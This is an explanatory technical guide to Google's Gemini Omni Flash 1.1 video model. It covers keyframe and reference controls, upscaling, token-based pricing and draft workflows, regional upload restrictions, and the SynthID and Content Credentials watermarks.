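Developers can make each image's role explicit by adding the tags `<FIRST_FRAME>` and `<LAST_FRAME>` to the prompt. For requests with many files, Google suggests starting the prompt by assigning each file a role, such as Image1 as the first frame and Image2 as the last. The prompt then ends with a plain sentence repeating the instruction, such as "Use this image as the starting frame".

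Omni 1.1 also keeps Veo's rule that a last frame can only be used with a first frame. Runware's *First and last frame control in Gemini Omni Flash 1.1* explains that without a first frame, the model has no opening state to move away from. A developer who only knows how a shot should end, for example on a company's logo, must also make an opening image.

If the developer declares the same image as both the first and the last frame, the video loops, but the direction of movement can still change abruptly at each repeat. For example, a child on a swing passes the lowest point in both directions, and a still image of that moment may look the same either way. If the clip starts with the swing moving forward and ends with it moving back, the swing will suddenly reverse when the video repeats. To avoid this, the prompt should describe a complete cycle of the motion.

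Google also shows a less literal loop. The camera zooms into a television that shows the woman and the scene from the start of the video, so the end of the shot leads back to its beginning.

### Many routes between two images

Two images fix where a shot starts and ends, but many different videos could connect them. Suppose a propeller has three identical blades, and in the second image they stand 30 degrees further clockwise than in the first. Because the propeller looks the same after every third of a turn, the images fit any rotation of

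30° + *k* × 120°

where *k* is a whole number. The propeller may have turned 30 degrees clockwise (*k* = 0), 90 degrees anticlockwise (*k* = −1) or more than a full turn clockwise (*k* = 3).

This problem arises even when only one frame is missing, and Omni has to fill in 238 frames in a ten-second clip with two keyframes. *Multiple Hypothesis Flow Estimation for Video Frame Interpolation under Matching Ambiguity* (2026) tests the one-frame case on 1,000 sets of three frames, chosen because they show flames, snow, rain, windmills, propellers or very fast movement.

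The prompt rules out some of the ways to get from the first frame to the last. Of those that remain, the model is more likely to generate ones that match the motion it learned from its training videos, which presumably contained many panning cameras and few melting walls. In a system like Wan's, the random starting noise determines which one it generates, so the same two images and prompt can produce a different video each time.

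The main example in *Gemini Omni*, Google DeepMind's guide to writing prompts, starts with an image of a man in a patterned suit and red sunglasses playing the drums and ends with one of a ballerina spinning in front of two saxophone players. The camera could pull back until everyone is in the picture, or the drummer could walk across the hall to join the others. The prompt calls for a whip-pan, a very fast sideways turn of the camera, and adds "One continuous shot, no jump cuts." It doesn't specify whether the camera turns left or right, when it turns, or what it passes on the way.

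The example is also fairly easy, because a whip-pan blurs the picture and viewers see little of the route that Omni had to invent. Film editors have long used whip-pans to hide cuts for the same reason. A slow walking shot from the drums to the dancer would be a harder test.

The prompt mentions one saxophonist, but the image has two. If the image is a true keyframe, both players should appear at the end regardless of the prompt. Google DeepMind recommends describing the first frame, the camera movement and the last frame, while Runware considers it a waste to describe the first and last frames because the model already has the images. Neither company has published a comparison of the two approaches. Describing only the movement between the frames at least avoids contradictions like the one about the saxophonists.

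### Choosing the images

Runware advises choosing two images that could come from the same shot, with the same camera position, lens and framing, and matching object shapes. The model then only has to generate the change between them.

In Runware's main example, an empty living room fills with furniture. The first and last frames both show the room from the doorway, with the same floorboards, window and closed door. The prompt describes the sofa settling against the wall and the rug unrolling, and includes an instruction to keep the camera still. Runware says without this instruction the model tends to add a slight camera drift, which conflicts with the two fixed frames.

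Runware suggests generating both the first and last frames as images and restating the first prompt in the second so that they match, for example by describing "the same box on the same table", but now open. It also recommends clips of about six seconds for a single change and eight to ten seconds for several changes in sequence.

The first and last images don't always have to match. Another of Runware's examples starts with a dress lying flat, shot from above, and ends with a model wearing it. Runware says this works because the prompt describes the change as a transformation. These examples come from a seller, so they are better evidence of what is possible than of how often it works.

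### How keyframes constrain a model

Google has not explained how Omni fixes the first and last frames. *K2V* (O'Mahony, Olmeda Reino et al., 2026) describes how to do it in Wan2.2, a later version of Alibaba's model.

Wan2.2 normally accepts one image, as the first frame. The program places it in front of 80 plain grey frames and compresses the sequence as a video. It also adds a mask of ones and zeros that marks which frames are real. The network receives the compressed sequence and the mask alongside the noisy grid at every step from noise to video.

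To fix another frame, the researchers replace its grey placeholder with an image and update the mask. This only works at the end of each block of four frames that the autoencoder merges, which is every quarter of a second at Wan2.2's frame rate. The method needs no further training, probably because Wan's original training included interpolation. The network processes the whole clip at once, so it can use the keyframes on both sides when it generates the frames between them.

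O'Mahony and colleagues used this to make videos follow physical laws more closely. A language model planned how a scene should develop over five seconds, and an image model drew the keyframes. They scored the results out of 100 on Physics-IQ Verified, a benchmark that compares generated videos with real recordings of the same events and allows for the natural difference between two real takes.

| What the larger Wan2.2 model received | Score |
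| --- | --- |
| First frame and the original description | 32.2 |
| First and last frames and a fuller description | 48.6 |
| The same, with more keyframes in between | 56.0 |

The first score covers the whole benchmark and the others cover only its central camera view, but this probably matters little, because the full method scored 55.0 on the whole benchmark. A last frame therefore seems to help a lot, provided it shows a physically correct outcome. The fuller description accounts for only a small part of the gain, since the full method scored 2.1 points lower with the original description.

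The researchers also gave a smaller Wan2.2 model evenly spaced frames from the real recordings. Its score rose from 27.7 with one frame to 67.4 with six.

Omni 1.1 accepts keyframes only at the start and end of a shot. To set a frame in the middle, a developer can make two shots, using the same image as the last frame of the first and the first frame of the second, and join them in other software. Both shots will match that image, but a still image contains no information about speed or sound, so the motion may jerk and the sound may break at the join.

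Even with several keyframes, balls in *K2V* sometimes curved between two of them when they should have rolled straight. Wan2.2 also tended to invent movement between two identical keyframes placed far apart. To keep a scene still, O'Mahony and colleagues had to repeat the image every second and freeze the video once everything had come to rest. Without these measures, the score fell from 56.0 to 51.9.

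A frozen picture would also start and end on the same frame, so some invented movement is useful in a loop. But if Omni behaves like Wan2.2, a developer who wants only the steam above a cup to move should say in the prompt that everything else stays still.

### Whether the keyframes really appear

A model can also produce a good video that leaves out the images it was supposed to show. *KeyFrame-Compass* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested nine video models for this, including the first Omni Flash. Each model received three to twelve images and had to make a video that showed them all in the right order.

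The researchers counted an image as present if some frame in the expected part of the video resembled it closely enough, both in content and pixel by pixel. With detailed prompts, Omni Flash reproduced 62% of the images, while ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 reproduced 96%. The table shows the four models with the best overall scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, for videos of up to ten seconds. Fidelity combines how many images appeared with how closely they matched.

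| Model | Keyframe fidelity | Video quality | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seedance 2.0 | 0.807 | 0.850 | 0.807 |
| Omni Flash | 0.483 | 0.861 | 0.744 |
| Kling 3.0 Omni | 0.665 | 0.813 | 0.738 |
| LTX-2.3 | 0.855 | 0.557 | 0.659 |

Omni Flash made the best-looking videos, but it often used the keyframes only as references, keeping an image's framing, lighting and action while changing the layout, the objects or a character's appearance. LTX-2.3 reproduced the images faithfully, but sometimes joined them with abrupt, slideshow-like changes or with bodies that melted from one pose into the next.

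Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model, helped score video quality and might have favoured Omni Flash. However, human experts who compared videos from five of the models ranked those models in nearly the same order for quality. Some of the researchers belong to the Kling team, whose model finished just behind Omni Flash.

These results don't show how well Omni 1.1 keeps to its keyframes, because Omni Flash had no control for the last frame at the time, and the test used at least three images per video, while Omni 1.1 can fix two. They still give developers a reason to compare the last frame of the output with the image they supplied, which is a simple check. A slightly different sofa at the end of a property listing may be harmless, but an advert needs to end on the right product.

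### References

References are more useful than keyframes when the subject matters more than the exact picture. If an image of a woman in a doorway is used as a keyframe, the video has to start or end in that doorway, but if the same image is used as a reference, she can appear on a beach, seen from another angle.

The Agent Platform accepts up to ten images and three videos per prompt, according to Google Cloud. One of Google's examples uses six reference images for a ten-second fashion sequence. The prompt divides the sequence into three parts, each with a different person holding a different object.

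Each reference has a numbered tag, such as IMAGE_REF_0 or VIDEO_REF_0. The tags are numbered from zero, but in the longer declarations the files are numbered from one, so IMAGE_REF_0 can refer to Image1. If Image1 is the first frame and Image2 is the only reference, IMAGE_REF_0 refers to Image2 instead. The numbers are easy to mix up, and a mistake could apply a reference to the wrong character, for example by giving one character another's coat.

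An image can also hold a storyboard, a set of panels showing the main events of a story. In its sample prompt, Google DeepMind asks Omni to follow the panels in order from the top left and fit the story into ten seconds. The panels guide the middle of the video, which keyframes can't do in Omni 1.1, but the model doesn't have to reproduce any panel exactly.

Video references were faulty in the June preview but work in Omni 1.1, which accepts up to three clips of up to three seconds each. Pletor gives a limit of 15 seconds per clip for the later Omni 1.2.

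A three-second video reference has 72 frames at Omni's frame rate, enough to show a face from several sides as a person turns, or the way someone walks. A photograph would show only one side of the face, and the model would have to fill in the rest.

Omni ignores the sound in reference clips, so it can copy a speaking woman's appearance but not her voice. It also ignores the music in a clip of a dancer, so the prompt has to describe the beat if the new video needs one.

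Google recommends video references mainly for likenesses, and its documentation describes the tag as a way to show a character or object. But Google DeepMind also promotes references for motion and style, and the most ambitious example in Google's announcement depends on motion.

### Three dances in one scene

That example combines three clips of dancers with images of three animal characters and a large open space. The prompt asks for all three characters to dance together in one continuous shot, each with the movements from a different clip. The prompt uses file names, but a developer could use tags instead. If the files went into the request in numerical order, the tags would be:

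| Character | Dance | Clip | Tag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Octopus | Hip hop | dance1.mp4 | VIDEO_REF_0 |
| Bear | Breakdance | dance2.mp4 | VIDEO_REF_1 |
| Dog | Classical | dance3.mp4 | VIDEO_REF_2 |

Google warns in its documentation that "referencing or reasoning across multiple videos is not supported" and that attempts may lead to worse performance or unexpected results. The line just above this warning allows three reference clips. Both lines were still there at the end of October, two months after the release.

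Google may mean only that Omni can't relate one video to another, for example by working out which of two dancers is faster and copying that one. The dance prompt doesn't need this, because it assigns each clip to one character. But the warning also covers "referencing" several videos, which the dance prompt does. Alternatively, the feature may work some of the time, and Google may have chosen a good result for its announcement. Google doesn't say how many attempts the example took.

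Developers can try using three clips but shouldn't build a product that depends on that working. It is safer to generate each dance from one clip per request and combine the results in other software, but the dancers wouldn't react to one another, and the developer would have to match the light and shadows.

Google includes an example that uses one image as the first frame and another as a reference, but Runware rejects any request that combines a keyframe with a reference. Runway, a different company, warns in its help page *Creating with Gemini Omni Flash* that videos made with the June model from a first frame and a reference sometimes cut to the reference image at the end, as if it were a last frame. Runway suggests trimming that frame or generating the video again without the reference.

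### When to set the task parameter

The optional task parameter, which developers can use to force an extension, has five values: text_to_video, image_to_video, reference_to_video, edit and extend.

As with extensions, Google recommends setting the parameter only when the prompt alone fails, but doesn't say what constraints it adds. One likely drawback is that the parameter takes a single value for the whole request, while tags give each file its own role. For example, a request with a first frame and a reference image fits both image_to_video and reference_to_video. The parameter also has no separate value for interpolation.

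Google's samples are inconsistent about how to specify an image's role. In Google Cloud's *Generate videos from references*, the simplest sample, which keeps no record on Google's servers, sets reference_to_video and also includes a request in the prompt to use the images as references. The samples that do keep a record include the same request but omit the parameter. In the Gemini API documentation, the sample that sets image_to_video is the one with the fish, although its prompt includes an instruction not to show the drawing.

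Uploaded videos are the most likely source of confusion, because Omni can edit them, extend them or use them as references. Suppose a developer uploads three seconds of a woman standing in a kitchen, with the prompt "She is playing the violin." Omni could add a violin to the kitchen footage, or use the footage as a reference for a new video of the same woman, perhaps in a concert hall. Artlist avoids this ambiguity by letting users choose whether to edit a video or use it as a reference.

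In the Gemini API, the developer could first rewrite the prompt as "The woman in VIDEO_REF_0 is playing the violin in a concert hall", with the tag in angle brackets. If Omni still edited the kitchen footage, they could add the sentence Google suggests, "Do not use them as a source for video editing." Under Google's advice, they would set the task to reference_to_video only if that also failed.

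## 360p drafts, 4K upscaling and what a video costs

The price of an Omni 1.1 video depends mainly on its length and resolution. Developers can choose from four resolutions, with these frame sizes according to Runware's *Gemini Omni Flash 1.1*:

| Setting | Widescreen frame | Pixels per frame | Compared with 720p |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 360p | 640 × 360 | 230,400 | A quarter |
| 720p (default) | 1,280 × 720 | 921,600 | – |
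| 1080p (upscaled) | 1,920 × 1,080 | 2,073,600 | 2.25 times |
| 4K (upscaled) | 3,840 × 2,160 | 8,294,400 | 9 times |

Developers set the resolution in a request field separate from the prompt. One of Google's 4K demonstrations, a close-up of maple leaves, also has "4k" at the end of its prompt, but that probably affects only the style of the picture. A developer who writes "4k" in the prompt and leaves the resolution field empty should expect 720p.

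### How upscaling adds detail

To turn a 720p frame into a 4K frame, software has to produce nine pixels for every original pixel. The simplest method calculates the new pixels from their neighbours. If one pixel has a brightness of 100 and the next has 160, the two new pixels between them get 120 and 140. The larger picture is smooth but contains no more detail than the small one, so the edge of a leaf looks soft on a big screen.

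To train an AI upscaler, engineers shrink sharp footage and teach a network to restore the original. The network can't restore it exactly, because shrinking destroys information. Suppose each pixel in the small version is the average of nine pixels in the sharp one. A value of 100 could come from nine pixels of 100, as on a plain wall, or from three columns of pixels with values of 40, 100 and 160, as in striped fur.

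A network trained only to keep its average error small tends to produce something between the possible answers, which looks blurred again. A generative upscaler produces one plausible answer instead. It can work much like Wan's process for making a video from noise, except that the network also receives the low-resolution video as a guide at every step. The stripes it adds may look right, but they were not in the low-resolution video.

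The added detail also has to stay consistent from frame to frame. If an upscaler processed each frame separately, it might draw a chipmunk's hairs differently 24 times a second, and the fur would seem to crawl. Video upscalers therefore usually process several frames together. In filmed footage, neighbouring frames can also supply real detail, because a small camera movement samples slightly different points on the same leaf. A generated leaf has no real detail to recover, so an upscaler can only keep the detail it adds consistent.

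Google has not explained how it upscales Omni's videos. Its 4K demonstrations show fish, a chipmunk and maple leaves, and viewers can't tell whether the individual scales, hairs and veins are correct. A product label would be a harder test, because an upscaler could turn print that is illegible at 720p into sharp letters that spell the wrong words. Upscaling doesn't normally correct larger mistakes either, so a hand with six fingers would probably still have six.

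### The official prices

Google charges for video by the token. On 28 August, the day after the release, Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform* listed a price of $17.50 per million tokens of video output and a number of tokens per second for each resolution. The price of one second is therefore

tokens per second × $17.50 ÷ 1,000,000

| Setting | Tokens per second | Price per second | Price of ten seconds |
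| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 360p | 1,931 | $0.034 | $0.34 |
| 720p | 5,792 | $0.101 | $1.01 |
| 1080p | 8,688 | $0.152 | $1.52 |
| 4K | 17,376 | $0.304 | $3.04 |

These prices include sound. Google rounds the 720p price to $0.10 per second.

The token counts at the other resolutions are almost exactly a third, one and a half times and three times the 720p count, which suggests Google chose them to set prices. They probably don't measure how many pieces of video the model handles internally.

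A 4K video costs only three times as much as a 720p one, although it has nine times as many pixels. This fits Google's statement that 4K is upscaled. In a system like Wan's, generating 4K directly would require about 81 times as much self-attention computation as generating 720p.

Later prices support the same conclusion. By 30 November, Google Cloud also listed a charge for upscaling an existing video: 2,896 tokens per second from 720p to 1080p, and 11,584 from 720p to 4K. Adding these to the 5,792 tokens for a second of 720p video gives

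5,792 + 2,896 = 8,688
5,792 + 11,584 = 17,376

These are exactly the August rates for 1080p and 4K, so a customer who requests a 4K video seems to pay for generating it at 720p and then for upscaling it.

Omni 1.1 added new controls but costs the same at 720p as the first Omni Flash, which Google listed at the same token price of $17.50 and the same 5,792 tokens on 9 August. Google cut the token price to $12.00 with Omni 1.2 in November but left Omni 1.1 at $17.50.

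The table below compares Omni 1.1 with the three versions of Veo 3.1, in dollars per second of video with sound.

| Model | 360p | 720p | 1080p | 4K |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Omni 1.1 | 0.034 | 0.101 | 0.152 | 0.304 |
| Veo 3.1 Lite | – | 0.05 | 0.08 | – |
| Veo 3.1 Fast | – | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.30 |
| Veo 3.1 | – | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.60 |

At 720p, Omni 1.1 costs about a quarter as much as the full version of Veo 3.1. It costs about the same as Veo 3.1 Fast except at 1080p, where it costs about 27% more. Veo also has lower prices for silent video, such as $0.08 per second for Veo 3.1 Fast at 720p. Google lists no silent rate for Omni, so a developer who plans to replace the soundtrack still pays for the generated one.

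Resellers set their own prices. Runware charges $0.036, $0.10, $0.16 and $0.32 per second for the four resolutions. That is slightly less than Google charges at 720p and about 5 to 7% more at the others.

Omni 1.1 has no free tier or batch discount in the Gemini API, according to *Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash pricing* (Adi, 2026). Many of Google's text models have both. Because developers need a paid account to make videos with Omni, the Interactions API's one-day storage period for free accounts should not affect those videos.

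On the Agent Platform, Google charges only for requests that succeed. A request that returns a flawed video, such as one of a woman with three arms, still counts as a success, so the developer pays for it.

### What the inputs cost

Developers also pay $1.50 per million tokens for input. An image counts as 1,120 tokens, a second of audio as 32 and a second of video as up to 5,792. The model's text output, including its reasoning, costs $9.00 per million tokens.

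These charges are small next to the price of the finished video. Google's example with three dancing animals uses four images and three clips. If each clip lasts the full three seconds, the images cost less than a cent and the clips about eight cents:

4 × 1,120 × $1.50 ÷ 1,000,000 = $0.007
9 × 5,792 × $1.50 ÷ 1,000,000 = $0.078

The ten seconds of 720p output cost $1.01, so the request comes to about $1.10, plus a little for the prompt and reasoning.

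Edits cost about as much as new videos, because Omni returns a complete new clip each time. Making a violin invisible in a ten-second video costs $1.01 for the output, plus up to $0.09 for the original clip as input. Five such edits would cost more than $5, however small the changes.

### The output limit and the ten-second clip

Google Cloud lists a maximum output of 57,920 tokens per request for Omni 1.1. That is exactly ten seconds of 720p video at 5,792 tokens per second, which costs $1.01 at $17.50 per million video tokens. Google doesn't explain the figure, but it is probably the ten-second limit expressed in tokens.

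The token limit doesn't fit the other resolutions. Ten seconds of 4K video is billed as 173,760 tokens, three times the limit, yet Google Cloud lists 4K as a supported resolution on the same page. The limit may apply only to the 720p video generated before upscaling. Or Google may have carried the number over from the first Omni Flash, which produced only 720p.

Clips are cheaper at 360p because the same number of tokens would cover 30 seconds, but Google still limits each generation to ten seconds.

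### What "up to 60% faster" means

Google recommends 360p for drafts. In its announcement, it claims that 360p videos cost a third as much as 720p videos and that generation is up to 60% faster. The price list confirms the price difference. The speed figure is "based on system throughput", according to a footnote.

Throughput is the number of videos a group of chips finishes in a given time, which differs from how long one user waits. If the chips make 100 clips an hour at 720p and 160 at 360p, throughput is 60% higher at 360p. If they make one clip at a time, each clip takes 36 seconds at 720p and 22.5 seconds at 360p, so the wait is 37.5% shorter.

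The chips could reach the same throughput without making any single clip faster. They might process either ten 720p clips or sixteen 360p clips at once, with each batch taking six minutes. This again gives 100 or 160 clips an hour, but the user waits six minutes either way. The higher throughput would still shorten the queue when many people are waiting.

If the whole gain went into making each clip faster, a one-minute wait would therefore fall to 37.5 seconds, rather than by 60% to 24 seconds. Even 37.5 seconds is the best case, because the footnote qualifies the gain with "up to".

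Google says in its documentation that generation takes more time for longer or higher-resolution videos and when the service is busy. Google Cloud's *Edit videos* warns that generation can take over a minute. Neither source gives separate times for 360p and 720p. A developer could measure the difference by sending the same prompt ten times at each resolution, alternating between them so that a busy period affects both. With three-second clips, the test would cost about $4.

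The claimed speedup is modest, given that a 360p video has a quarter of the pixels of a 720p one. Some of the work, such as generating the sound or reasoning about the prompt, may take as long at any resolution. The price falls further than the machine time. If 360p raises throughput by 60% and cuts the price to a third, Google earns about 53% as much per hour of machine time from drafts as from 720p videos (1.6 ÷ 3). Google may accept this because cheap drafts encourage people to try more ideas and then pay for a final version.

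### Whether the final version matches the draft

A low-resolution draft is most useful if the developer can get the same video at a higher resolution. Whether Omni 1.1 allows this depends on the product.

In Google Flow, the final version appears to be an enlarged copy of the draft. Google (2026) describes drafting a clip at 360p and then downloading it at 720p, which it calls upscaling. The download should keep the draft's movement, such as the way a dog turns its head, but its frames will contain invented detail. A video generated at 720p from the start doesn't need upscaling to reach that resolution.

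Google's Gemini API documentation for Omni 1.1 doesn't list a task that upscales an existing video. The documented way to get a 720p version is to send the prompt again with the resolution set to 720p. This generates a new video, so details may change. For example, a dog may turn its head later or in the other direction.

Reusing the draft's random starting noise would not solve this. With each finished video, Runware returns a "seed", the number that determines the noise, but it lists no way to send a seed with a request. Even if users could send one, a 720p video in a system like Wan's starts from a larger grid of noise than a 360p video, so the same seed would not give the same starting point.

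The upscaling charges that Google Cloud later listed include 2,896 tokens per second for 360p to 720p and 5,792 for 360p to 1080p. Google Cloud doesn't say which Omni models can use upscaling. Pletor mentions a "dedicated upscaler" only in its description of Omni 1.2, so Omni 1.1 may not have one in the API.

A developer could keep a new 720p version closer to the draft by using the draft's first and last frames as keyframes. The movement in between could still differ, and the keyframes would have only a quarter of the pixels of a 720p frame. Google recommends high-resolution images for image-to-video requests, so it would help to enlarge the keyframes with an image model first.

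The developer could also send a follow-up to the draft, asking for the same video at 720p. Google doesn't describe this use, and each turn in a conversation produces a new video, so the result would probably differ slightly from the draft. The follow-up would cost at least as much as a fresh 720p generation.

### The cost of trying several versions

Suppose a developer makes eight ten-second versions of a shot and keeps one. At Google's rounded price of $0.10 per second, eight 720p versions cost $8.00. Eight 360p drafts cost about $2.67, and a new 720p version of the best one adds $1.00, for a total of $3.67. The exact token prices give slightly higher figures:

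| Method | Drafts | Final version | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Eight versions at 720p, keep the best | $8.11 | – | $8.11 |
| Eight drafts at 360p, then a new 720p video | $2.70 | $1.01 | $3.72 |
| Eight drafts at 360p, then upscale one to 720p | $2.70 | $0.51 | $3.21 |
| Eight drafts at 360p, then a new 4K video | $2.70 | $3.04 | $5.74 |
| Eight versions at 4K, keep the best | $24.33 | – | $24.33 |

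The third row applies the November upscaling charge at Omni 1.1's token price. This option is available only if Google offers upscaling for Omni 1.1.

Drafting at 360p saves more than half the cost in the second row, but the comparison slightly favours drafting. A developer who makes eight 720p versions already has the video they chose, while one who drafts must generate a new version from a prompt that worked once, and it may be worse. Drafting is still cheaper with five attempts at the final version, which bring the total to $7.77 compared with $8.11, but a sixth makes it more expensive.

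Drafts are best for judging what the prompt controls fairly reliably, such as framing, order of events and camera movement. They are less useful for choosing a particular facial expression, because the next video may not repeat it. They also hide small details. A face that takes up a tenth of the frame's height is only 36 pixels high at 360p, too small to judge how well the model draws eyes.

Google suggests an app called the Draft Room, which makes three or four 360p drafts that differ in one respect so that the user can compare them. Four ten-second drafts cost $1.35. Two videos from an identical prompt also differ, so if a draft with evening light has better camera movement, the light may not be the reason. Running one of the prompts a second time costs another 34 cents and shows how much the results vary by chance.

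### The cost of a 40-second scene

A 40-second scene needs a ten-second clip and three ten-second extensions. If Google charges for each second of new footage once, the output costs:

| Setting | 40 seconds of output |
| --- | --- |
| 360p | $1.35 |
| 720p | $4.05 |
| 1080p | $6.08 |
| 4K | $12.16 |

Google doesn't say how it bills extensions. If it charged for the whole video each time, the developer would pay for 10, 20, 30 and then 40 seconds, and the 720p scene would cost $10.14. This is unlikely, because the output limit corresponds to ten seconds of 720p video.

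The earlier footage also counts as input. If Google charges only for the ten seconds of context that the model uses, the input for three extensions costs 26 cents, which brings the total to about $4.31 at 720p. If it charges for all the earlier footage, the input costs 52 cents. But 30 seconds of video at the full input rate is 173,760 tokens, more than the Agent Platform's input limit of 131,072, so Google probably counts only the context.

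Veo 3.1 Fast costs almost the same. An eight-second clip with five seven-second extensions makes a 43-second video, which costs $4.30 at 720p if Google bills only the new footage.

Few people will get every step right the first time. Three attempts at each of the four steps in 720p triple the output cost to $12.16, the same as one attempt at each step in 4K. With three 360p drafts and one 720p version per step, the output costs $8.11.

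If the developer drafts the whole scene at 360p and then remakes it at 720p, the new first clip may end differently from the draft. The next prompt, such as "she closes the door", makes no sense if the new clip ends with the door already closed. It is safer to finish the first clip at 720p, draft several continuations at 360p, and remake the chosen one at 720p before drafting the next clip.

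## Where the model is available and what is restricted

On 27 August 2026, Google released Omni 1.1 to developers in the Gemini API and Google AI Studio, to companies on the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, and to subscribers to its paid AI plans (Plus, Pro and Ultra) in Google Flow worldwide. For the Gemini app, Google announced only scene extension, for subscribers to the same three plans. It did not say whether they would also get keyframes, video references or 4K there. The announcement doesn't mention YouTube, where the first Omni Flash had been free since May.

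### Stable in one service, a preview in another

Google lists Omni 1.1 as "stable" in the Gemini API, where it has been generally available since the day of release, according to the API's changelog. On the Agent Platform, Google Cloud lists a version with the same release date, but with "preview" in its name and "Preview" as its launch stage. Google doesn't explain the difference.

A company that wants the stable version therefore has to use the Gemini API instead of Google's enterprise service. Even the enterprise service doesn't offer provisioned throughput, which is processing capacity reserved in advance, so a business with a deadline has to share capacity with other customers.

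According to TrustList's software directory page *Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash* (2026), Google planned to redirect all requests for Omni 1.1 to its successor, Omni 1.2, from 3 December. That is 98 days after Omni 1.1's release. Programs that still request Omni 1.1 by name should now get videos from Omni 1.2.

### What business partners said

In its August announcement, Google named four companies that use Omni Flash through the Agent Platform. It said Adobe had built the model into Firefly, its generative AI product, but did not quote anyone from Adobe.

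The first of the other three supplied quotations is from Itay Schiff, creative director of Figma Weave, where design teams build on AI-generated material. He called Omni Flash "one of the strongest video models" available there and welcomed the extensions, the richer references and 4K. Jamie Umpherson, Runway's chief creative officer, was more restrained, calling it "another way for our users to move quickly between ideas". Louisa Guo, vice president of marketing at GMI Cloud, which gives creators access to many companies' models, praised its accuracy in educational videos, where "the details hold up under scrutiny".

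All four companies offer the model to their own customers, so they have a commercial interest in its reputation. Guo's claim would be the easiest to test, for example by asking biologists to count the mistakes in 50 clips about cells, but she gave no such figures. It is unclear how much the statements apply to Omni 1.1. They appeared on the day of its release, but they refer to "Gemini Omni Flash", and only Schiff mentions features that were new in August.

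### Restrictions on people and uploads

Google lists the main restrictions in its developer documentation, mostly without giving reasons. The list was unchanged on 29 October, two months after the release.

| What Google does not allow or support | Where | Reason given |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Uploading and editing images of minors | European Economic Area (EEA), Switzerland, UK | None |
| Uploading and editing images of "certain recognizable people" | Everywhere | None |
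| Editing or extending uploaded videos | EEA, Switzerland, UK | None |
| Voice editing | Everywhere | None in the documentation; in May, Google said it was still testing |
| Audio references | Everywhere in the Gemini API | None |

The EEA consists of the European Union, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. Under the first rule, a father in Dublin can't upload a photo of his daughter on a swing and have Omni animate it. The rule doesn't apply to a father in Toronto, but Google's safety filters might still block his request. The filters check the prompt and the finished video, and they vary by region.

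Google doesn't define "certain recognizable people". The phrase could cover only heads of government and film stars, or it could also include local newsreaders. A developer whose customers upload their own photos can't predict which photos Google will refuse, so the software needs to show a clear message when a photo is refused.

The rule on uploaded videos affects more ordinary work. Someone in Berlin can't upload footage of their street and ask Omni to cover it in snow, but they can ask Omni to generate a street and then add the snow, because Google allows edits to videos that the model made. The rule mentions editing and extending videos but not using them as references, so a European user may still be able to upload a three-second clip to show Omni how a person walks, though Google doesn't confirm this.

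Google applies the rule to "users" in these regions without saying whether that means developers or their customers, so a Canadian company with customers in France would have to ask. Google also doesn't say how it treats an Omni video that a European user downloads and later uploads again, which is both the model's output and an upload. The safest course is to finish all edits while Google still stores the conversation.

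Some other limits apply to everyone. For example, developers can't use a YouTube video as source material. Google fully supports prompts in English but has not evaluated other languages, so a prompt in Polish may not work well.

### Speech editing, withheld since May

Google said at the May launch that, apart from its avatar feature, it was holding back edits to audio and speech in videos while it tested them to "better understand how we can bring this capability to users responsibly". The Dutch version of the post, *Maak kennis met Gemini Omni*, adds that Google expected this to be one of the most common editing requests.

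Avatars are digital versions of users that look and sound like them. According to eWeek, Nicole Brichtova of Google DeepMind said users have to record themselves speaking a series of numbers before making an avatar. The Next Web reported that other outlets saw the limits on speech editing as a deliberate move away from altering voices without consent. Google itself cited only testing and responsible release.

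The limit doesn't seem to cover all sound. In one demonstration in the May post, a person touches a fern's leaves and Omni adds a harp note to each touch. In the August documentation, Google describes the restriction more narrowly, as one on voice editing. Developers can't change an actor's "Monday" to "Tuesday" in a finished clip, or make her voice deeper. They can write dialogue for a new clip, or for an extension of a clip that Omni made, but not for an uploaded clip in which someone is already talking.

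Audio references have been missing from the API since June, although Google promised in May that more kinds of audio input would follow "soon". On the day Omni 1.1 came out, Artlist listed audio references as "still deferred", and Google Cloud lists audio input as unsupported on the Agent Platform too. Developers therefore can't give Omni a song and ask for cuts on the beat, or a voice sample to keep a character's voice the same across clips. They can only describe the sound in the prompt.

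Google does let developers copy voices in a separate product. On 22 September, it released new text-to-speech models and a service that replicates a person's voice after verifying consent. These models produce only audio, so a developer would have to add the speech to an Omni video in other software, and the lips in the video would not match the new words.

### What SynthID and Content Credentials record

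Google marks Omni's videos with SynthID and Content Credentials. SynthID embeds a signal in the picture that is too faint for viewers to notice. Content Credentials are metadata stored in the file alongside the picture.

*SynthID-Image*, a 2025 paper about the version for still images, describes a detector that reads a string of bits (ones and zeros) from the watermark and counts how many are correct. In an unmarked picture, about half the bits would be correct by chance, so a picture must score well above half to count as marked. If the string had 100 bits, fewer than one in 1,000 unmarked pictures would have 66 or more correct.

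A viewer essentially learns only whether the detector found the mark, not what the prompt was or which parts of the video came from a camera. If the detector finds no mark, the video may still have been generated by a model that doesn't use SynthID.

Content Credentials can hold more detail. They follow a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose committee members include Amazon, Adobe and Microsoft, according to TechRadar's *AI-generated and edited images will soon be labeled in Google Search results*. Google also sits on the steering committee. *How we're increasing transparency for gen AI content with the C2PA* (Richardson, 2024), by Google's vice president for trust and safety, describes the aim as helping people understand how content was created and modified over time. An advert's credentials could show, for example, that an AI model generated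 the footage and that an editor later changed the colours in another program, if that program also supports the standard.

Content Credentials and SynthID make up for each other's weaknesses. Anyone with compatible software can read Content Credentials, but they are separate from the picture, so a website that converts an uploaded video may not carry them over to the new file. SynthID stays in the picture when the file format changes, but it carries less information and people need a suitable detector to find it.

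Google's statements about which products attach which mark don't fully agree:

| Where the video comes from | SynthID | Content Credentials |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini app, Google Flow, YouTube | Yes | Yes |
| Gemini API | Yes | Not mentioned in Google's developer documentation |
| Artlist | Yes | Yes, according to Artlist |

The first row comes from Google DeepMind's Omni page as it stood on 25 November. The English launch post mentions only SynthID, but the Dutch version says all Omni videos carry both SynthID and Content Credentials. The Dutch version and Artlist's note suggest that videos from the API also carry both. A developer can check for Content Credentials by opening a video in a program that reads them.

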